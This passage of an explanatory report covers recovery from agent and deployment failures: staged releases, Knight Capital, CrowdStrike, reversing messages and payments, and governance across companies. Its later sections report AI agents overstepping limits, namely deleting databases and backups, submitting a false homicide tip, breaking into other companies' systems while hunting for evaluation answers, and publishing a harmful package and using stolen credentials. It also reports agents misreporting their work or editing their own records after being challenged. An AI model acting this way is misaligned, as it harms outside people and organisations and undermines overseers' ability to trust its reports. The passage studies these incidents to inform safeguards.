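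Early reports also tend to overstate the loss, because people write them before the recovery is finished. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and Lemkin at first repeated the agent's claim that every version was destroyed. Both got their data back within days, so a count based only on the first posts would wrongly include two irreversible deletions.

Some failures leave hardly any public record. In the Railway forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo writes that Railway's built-in agent deleted a disk with about 400 MB of backups while investigating a connection error. The thread is marked as solved but has no replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone recovered the data. The reported deletion also seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that the built-in agent's destructive changes all wait for a user's review.

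The witnesses have interests too. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway and Prisma were promoting new safety features. An agent's own explanation deserves even more caution, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards that isn't the actual cause. The PocketOS agent, for example, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

### Staged release and the return to an earlier version

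Teams have more control over deployments because they can choose how many customers a new version reaches. In a staged release, the shop first installs the new pricing code on one of its 20 servers and watches for errors. If nothing goes wrong, it installs the code on five servers and then on all of them. If something goes wrong, it sends the affected customers' traffic back to servers running the old version.

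Suppose the shop receives 200 orders an hour, spread evenly over the servers, and the new code miscalculates one order in ten. In the first hour, a full release produces about 20 wrong orders, while a release to one server produces about one. But the shop also has less evidence, because the single server handles only ten orders. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the bug affects only one order in 100, the chance is under 10%, and the release will probably continue to the next stage. Staged release works best for frequent, obvious errors. To catch rarer or less obvious ones, the shop has to wait longer or compare each price with an independent calculation.

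Returning to the old version can fail because of data the new version has already written. Suppose a shop's old code stores a price of €21 as 21, and its new code stores it in cents as 2,100. After an hour the shop finds an unrelated bug and reinstalls the old code, which reads the 2,100 as euros. This restores the program but not the database, so the shop now charges some customers a hundred times too much. A staged release has this problem even without a rollback, because both versions use the same database at the same time.

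Programmers avoid this by spreading the change over several releases. The first adds a separate column for cents and fills in both columns. The next reads prices from the new column but keeps the old one up to date, so the shop can still go back to the earlier code. The shop deletes the old column only when everyone trusts the new version. This step ends the easy rollback, though it looks like tidying up. An agent asked to remove unused columns could do it weeks too early.

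Such mismatches are a common cause of failed upgrades. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang et al., 2021) examined 123 failed upgrades in eight widely used systems. About two thirds happened because the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two accidents from before coding agents were widespread show how badly a deployment can go even when a rollback is available. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight had installed new software on its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. That server still held a trading function that Knight no longer used. The new software reused the marker that had once switched this function on, so when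 marked orders reached the eighth server, the old function started trading and didn't stop.

Knight's staff then tried a rollback. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but the marked orders kept arriving and started the old function on those servers too. The rollback made the accident worse because it combined old code with new data. Knight could also have detected the fault earlier, since its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't treat them as alerts.

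On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update quickly, but that didn't repair the computers that already had it. CrowdStrike's review found that the update used 21 input values, while the software on the computers supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

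CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. People often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. The number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

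CrowdStrike had released new versions of its main program in stages but sent this type of update to everyone at once. It began staging these updates afterwards. An agent pipeline can easily have the same gap. The shop may test every change to its pricing code on one server first, while an agent's edit to the price table, or to another agent's instructions, takes effect everywhere immediately.

### How often rollback ends an outage

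Studies of cloud services are a better guide to how useful rollback is than famous accidents, because they include ordinary incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) covers 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. In more than 40% of them, engineers restored the service by rolling back a change, adding capacity or redirecting traffic to other machines, so rollback alone accounts for a smaller share. Nearly 80% of the incidents ended without a fix to the code or configuration, which suggests that engineers can often restore a service before they repair the underlying fault.

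Rollback can't end every outage, because many don't begin with a reversible change. About 60% of the Teams incidents had causes other than bugs in code or configuration, such as failures in infrastructure or other services. The share of incidents that rollback ended therefore doesn't measure how often it works when someone tries it. Restoring the service also doesn't correct data or payments that went wrong in the meantime.

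## Accident reports and rules on messages, payments and outside systems

Rolling back the shop's pricing code doesn't return the money that customers overpaid or erase the emails they have read. These effects are outside the shop's control, in a customer's memory, a bank's records or another company's computers. Correcting them depends on those other parties and on any rules they have agreed to follow, which are detailed for payments but almost nonexistent for messages.

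### Deleting a sent message

When the shop sends an email, its mail server passes a copy to the customer's mail server, and the shop can't change that copy afterwards. Deleting the message from the shop's Sent folder removes only the shop's copy. Outlook's recall function can remove a message from the recipient's mailbox only when sender and recipient belong to the same organisation. Even then, the recipient may already have read it, seen a preview on a phone or forwarded it. If the recipient is another company's agent, it may have acted on the message within seconds.

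Gmail holds each message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting, and its "Undo Send" button cancels the message during that time. The button can't recall a sent message either. Outlook on the web can hold messages for up to 10 seconds, and a rule in the classic desktop version can hold them for up to 120 minutes. These delays are a simple form of gating.

Suppose the email agent queues one message every two seconds, and after five minutes an employee notices that the amounts are wrong. With a 30-second sending delay, 135 of the 150 messages have already gone out and the employee can cancel only the last 15. With a two-hour delay, the employee can cancel all 150. The short delay suits a person who remembers a missing attachment just after pressing send, but agents seldom catch their own mistakes this way. In the LIMBO experiments, most agents that had left a duplicate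 reported the task as completed.

An agent may not get even the short delay, because Undo Send is a feature of Gmail's own apps, and Gmail's programming interface sends messages immediately. Before the PocketOS accident, Railway's 48-hour delay also didn't apply to requests made through its programming interface. The shop could tell its agent to save drafts for an employee to send, but Google's permission for writing drafts also allows sending. To enforce the rule, the shop needs its own tool that holds the permission and lets the agent only write drafts.

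### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A delay of minutes or hours doesn't help if nobody checks for weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers without Anthropic intending them. One was submitting a sensitive form.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page about an unsolved murder late on 18 July. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description"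 nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

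Most of that delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic notified them nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete.

In the inequality D + U < E, D was 72 days, and E never ran out because a spam filter on somebody else's website caught the tip before any investigator read it. In Perrow's terms, the filter was a buffer that happened to be there, since nobody at Anthropic had planned on it. A more convincing tip might have got through. If detectives had then questioned somebody because of it, a correction from Anthropic could have ended the inquiry but could not have undone the interview.

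The case also shows why a label on a tool may not be enough. In a browser, opening a menu and sending a tip to the police can both take the same kind of action, a click, so a gate has to detect what the page will do with it. An instruction to stop in time is weaker than a gate, because the model can ignore it. Fortune mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first.

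Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, a copy of the page that sent nothing would have worked just as well, and the text would have been harmless there.

Afterwards Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. This removes the hazard, but tests that need the live web have to wait. Anthropic then built software that blocked every case in its report, though this was a modest test because the developers already knew the cases.

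Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and did not say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred. Anthropic's report is good evidence that such actions can go unnoticed for months, but without those figures we can't tell how common they are.

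### Who can reverse a payment

Payments come with rules on who can take them back. The table compares the main kinds of payment under the rules in force at the end of 2025. Stripe processes payments for shops, and the European Payments Council writes the rulebooks for euro transfers.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation, not yet captured | The shop, by cancelling it | Until it expires, usually after about seven days for online payments at Stripe | Little or nothing, but the customer can't use the money meanwhile |
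| Captured card payment, by refund | The shop | While the customer's card or account can still receive money | The amount, and Stripe keeps its original fee |
| Captured card payment, by dispute | The customer's bank, at the customer's request | Usually up to 120 days at Visa | The shop can lose the amount and pays a fee, $15 at Stripe in the US |
| Ordinary euro bank transfer | The sender's bank can ask for it back, but the recipient usually has to agree | 10 banking days for duplicates and technical errors, 13 months for fraud, a wrong amount or a wrong account | Possibly a bank fee, and the whole amount if the recipient refuses |
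| Instant euro transfer | The same, though the money arrives within ten seconds | The same | The same |
| Bitcoin transfer | Only the recipient, by sending a new payment | No limit, and no obligation | A network fee, and the whole amount if the recipient refuses |

The customer's bank first authorises a card payment, which reserves the money, and the shop later captures it, which collects the money. Between authorisation and capture, the payment resembles a participant in two-phase commit that is ready to commit, except that the reservation expires. The shop can also capture less than the bank reserved. If an agent authorises €84 for four mugs and a check finds that the right price is €63, the shop captures €63 and the bank releases the rest.

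The pricing bug overcharged customers for a day. If the shop had waited a day between authorising and capturing each payment, and compared the prices in the meantime, it could have collected the correct amounts. It would then have avoided most of the repair work, including calculating refunds and sending apologies. The drawbacks are that the shop gets its money a day later and a few authorisations may expire or fail.

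After capture, the customer has more power to reverse the payment than the shop does. The customer can dispute a charge months after the shop thought it was settled. The shop has no such procedure for recovering a mistaken refund, so the card system can correct an agent's overcharges but not its excessive refunds.

The rules for reversing a bank transfer vary by country. In the United States, Nacha, which writes the rules for the ordinary transfer network, lets the sender reverse a payment within five banking days if it was a duplicate or had the wrong amount or recipient. The recipient doesn't have to consent, but the reversal can fail if the account is empty. In Europe, the procedure is mostly a request, and a recipient who has spent the money or thinks it was owed can refuse.

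A transfer is easiest to cancel before it starts. European law generally lets a payer cancel a scheduled transfer until the end of the business day before its date. If the shop's agent schedules all its transfers for tomorrow, an employee has the rest of today to review them. An instant transfer has no such slack. If the shop discovers a wrong amount when a customer calls 40 minutes later, an ordinary transfer may still be waiting at the bank, but an instant one has been in the customer's account for almost all of that time.

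Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer confirms a transfer. This catches a wrong account but not a wrong amount. British banks generally have to reimburse consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 if a fraudster tricked them into sending money. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the victim is compensated even if the fraudster keeps the money. The scheme doesn't cover a payer who sent too much by mistake, without any fraud.

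Bitcoin's designer wanted payments to be impractical to reverse, so that sellers needn't fear disputes. A transfer typically gets its first confirmation in about ten minutes, and cautious recipients wait about an hour for more. Before the first confirmation, the sender can try to replace the payment with one that offers a higher fee. After that, nobody can force a return. Some issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze an account. This stops the recipient from spending the tokens but doesn't by itself return them to the sender.

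So whether a payment is compensable, which the sources cited earlier disagree about, depends on the payment method. An agent with one "pay" tool might use any of these methods, so any single label for that tool would be wrong for some of them.

### Standards for payments by agents

The card rules assume that a person decided to pay. When an agent buys something, the customer may truthfully say they never approved it, even though the shop was given valid card details. Several standards from 2025 and 2026 are meant to record who authorised what.

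Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. A customer who is present signs the exact items and price, while one who wants the agent to buy later signs conditions such as a product, a maximum price and a deadline. In a dispute, the card company can compare the purchase with what the customer signed. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, limits the agent to a payment token that works for one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop remains the seller and handles refunds.

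In 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links a customer's instructions to the resulting purchase. Such records make it easier to decide who bears a loss, but getting money back still depends on the rules of the underlying payment method. With x402, a protocol Coinbase introduced in 2025, an agent typically pays a web service in stablecoins, and no card company handles disputes.

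An agent can also make mistakes within the limits of its authority. If a customer lets an agent buy running shoes for up to €100, it can still order the wrong size at €95. The signed record would then favour the shop, and the customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the €100 limit applies only to each payment, the agent could also spend €2,000 on 20 duplicate orders unless a second limit covers the total.

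These standards mainly cover buying. The shop's refund agent pays money out, so the shop would have to write its own equivalent of a mandate, such as a signed table of 300 order numbers with the amount for each.

### Agents under test that reached real systems

Messages and payments go where somebody meant an agent to send things, but in 2026 agents under test also reached organisations that had no part in the test. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to the evaluation, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

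On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 test records, in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic realised that its first search had missed some records, and it found the fourth incident among them. In all four cases the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

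One of the three had effects that withdrawal couldn't undo. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry where programmers download code. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it, including one at a security company. The model then obtained and used that company's credentials. Removing a package from a registry prevents new installations, but owners have to clean the computers that already have it. CrowdStrike's withdrawal likewise didn't repair crashed machines. A company can replace stolen credentials, but that doesn't erase what someone has already learned by using them.

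The third set of incidents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The American broadcaster KRDO counts ten such runs, one of them by an OpenAI model, and reports that the institute saw no evidence of real-world harm.

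In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and sent messages and files to real people. Another broadcaster, KEYT, reports that the agent modified earlier records after somebody challenged its actions. The ability to edit its own past messages, which looks like a form of undo, couldn't remove what people had already read and could make the investigation harder.

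| Case | What was affected | What nobody could take back | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation | Hugging Face's systems | Anything the models had read there | Hugging Face noticed |
| Anthropic's harmful package | 15 systems and a security company's credentials | The installations, and the use of the credentials | Anthropic searched its records |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Another organisation's system | Anything the model had read there | Anthropic found records its search had missed |
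| British tests | Real people and organisations | Messages that people had read | The institute reported it |
| Anthropic's internal cases | Servers and websites, some of them run by government agencies | Data the models had read | Mostly a review that began in July |

The last row covers the rest of the October report. In one case a model ran commands on a university's server. In another it queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic could pay the fee afterwards, but the agency would still have released the data without deciding to.

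Anthropic's records were complete enough to reveal the incidents, but for a long time nobody had looked for them. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The January incident was at least six months old when Anthropic found it, so even a rollback that took milliseconds would have made no practical difference.

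The later changes therefore aim to act earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The British institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic also notified everyone affected by the four incidents. Notification matters more when the damage is outside a company's own systems, because only the owners of those systems can repair it, and they can't start until they know about it.

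These cases come from tests. In several of them, models were asked to attack systems and ran without the safeguards that released models have, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a shop's refund agent would get into another company's computers. They are better evidence about recovery, because the organisations involved had skilled staff and detailed logs and still needed other people to clean up.

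### Why no single party can roll back a shared process

Even when every agent does what its owner wants, several companies may share a process that none of them can reverse alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such processes by how much common authority there is over the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, with "unilateral reach over the whole". Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

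Suppose the shop's buying agent orders 400 mugs from a supplier instead of 40. The supplier's agent accepts the order and buys more clay, and a courier's agent reserves a van. An hour later the shop notices the mistake and restores its database to its state before the order. Now the shop has no record of the order, but the supplier is still filling it. The remedy Elnozahy and colleagues describe is to roll back the receiver too, but the shop can't do that because it has no authority over the supplier's systems.

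| Who governs the agents | Who can stop them | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the shop, the pottery and the vans | That company | It cancels every step, though the clay may already be bought |
| Three companies trade in one marketplace | Each stops its own, and the marketplace may suspend accounts | The marketplace's rules can say who must cancel and who pays |
| Three companies deal over the open internet | Each stops its own | The shop asks, and the others may refuse |

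Besides lacking authority, the shop can't see the supplier's logs, so it doesn't know that the clay or the van exists. The supplier may have good reasons to keep those logs private. It may also have promised the next free van to someone else, and undoing the shop's mistake would then break that promise. A retraction helps only if each company passes it on faster than its agents pass on new work.

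Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach". They therefore ask, for each risk, who is in a position to act, and sometimes nobody is. Their framework draws on selected research and talks with industry, and it doesn't measure how often shared processes fail. But payments give it some support. Card networks are a working example of federated governance, with rules that bind banks and shops that have never dealt with each other. These rules are why a customer can recover a card payment from an unwilling seller. Bitcoin has no such authority, so a customer who pays that way depends on the seller agreeing to a refund.

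A company can use the same difference when it chooses where its agents work. For example, the shop can buy its mugs through a marketplace that allows free cancellation for 24 hours, and have an employee check the day's orders before that period ends. The supplier's agent waits until the next day to buy clay. Until then, a mistaken order exists only as a record in each company's database, and both companies have agreed in advance how to remove it.
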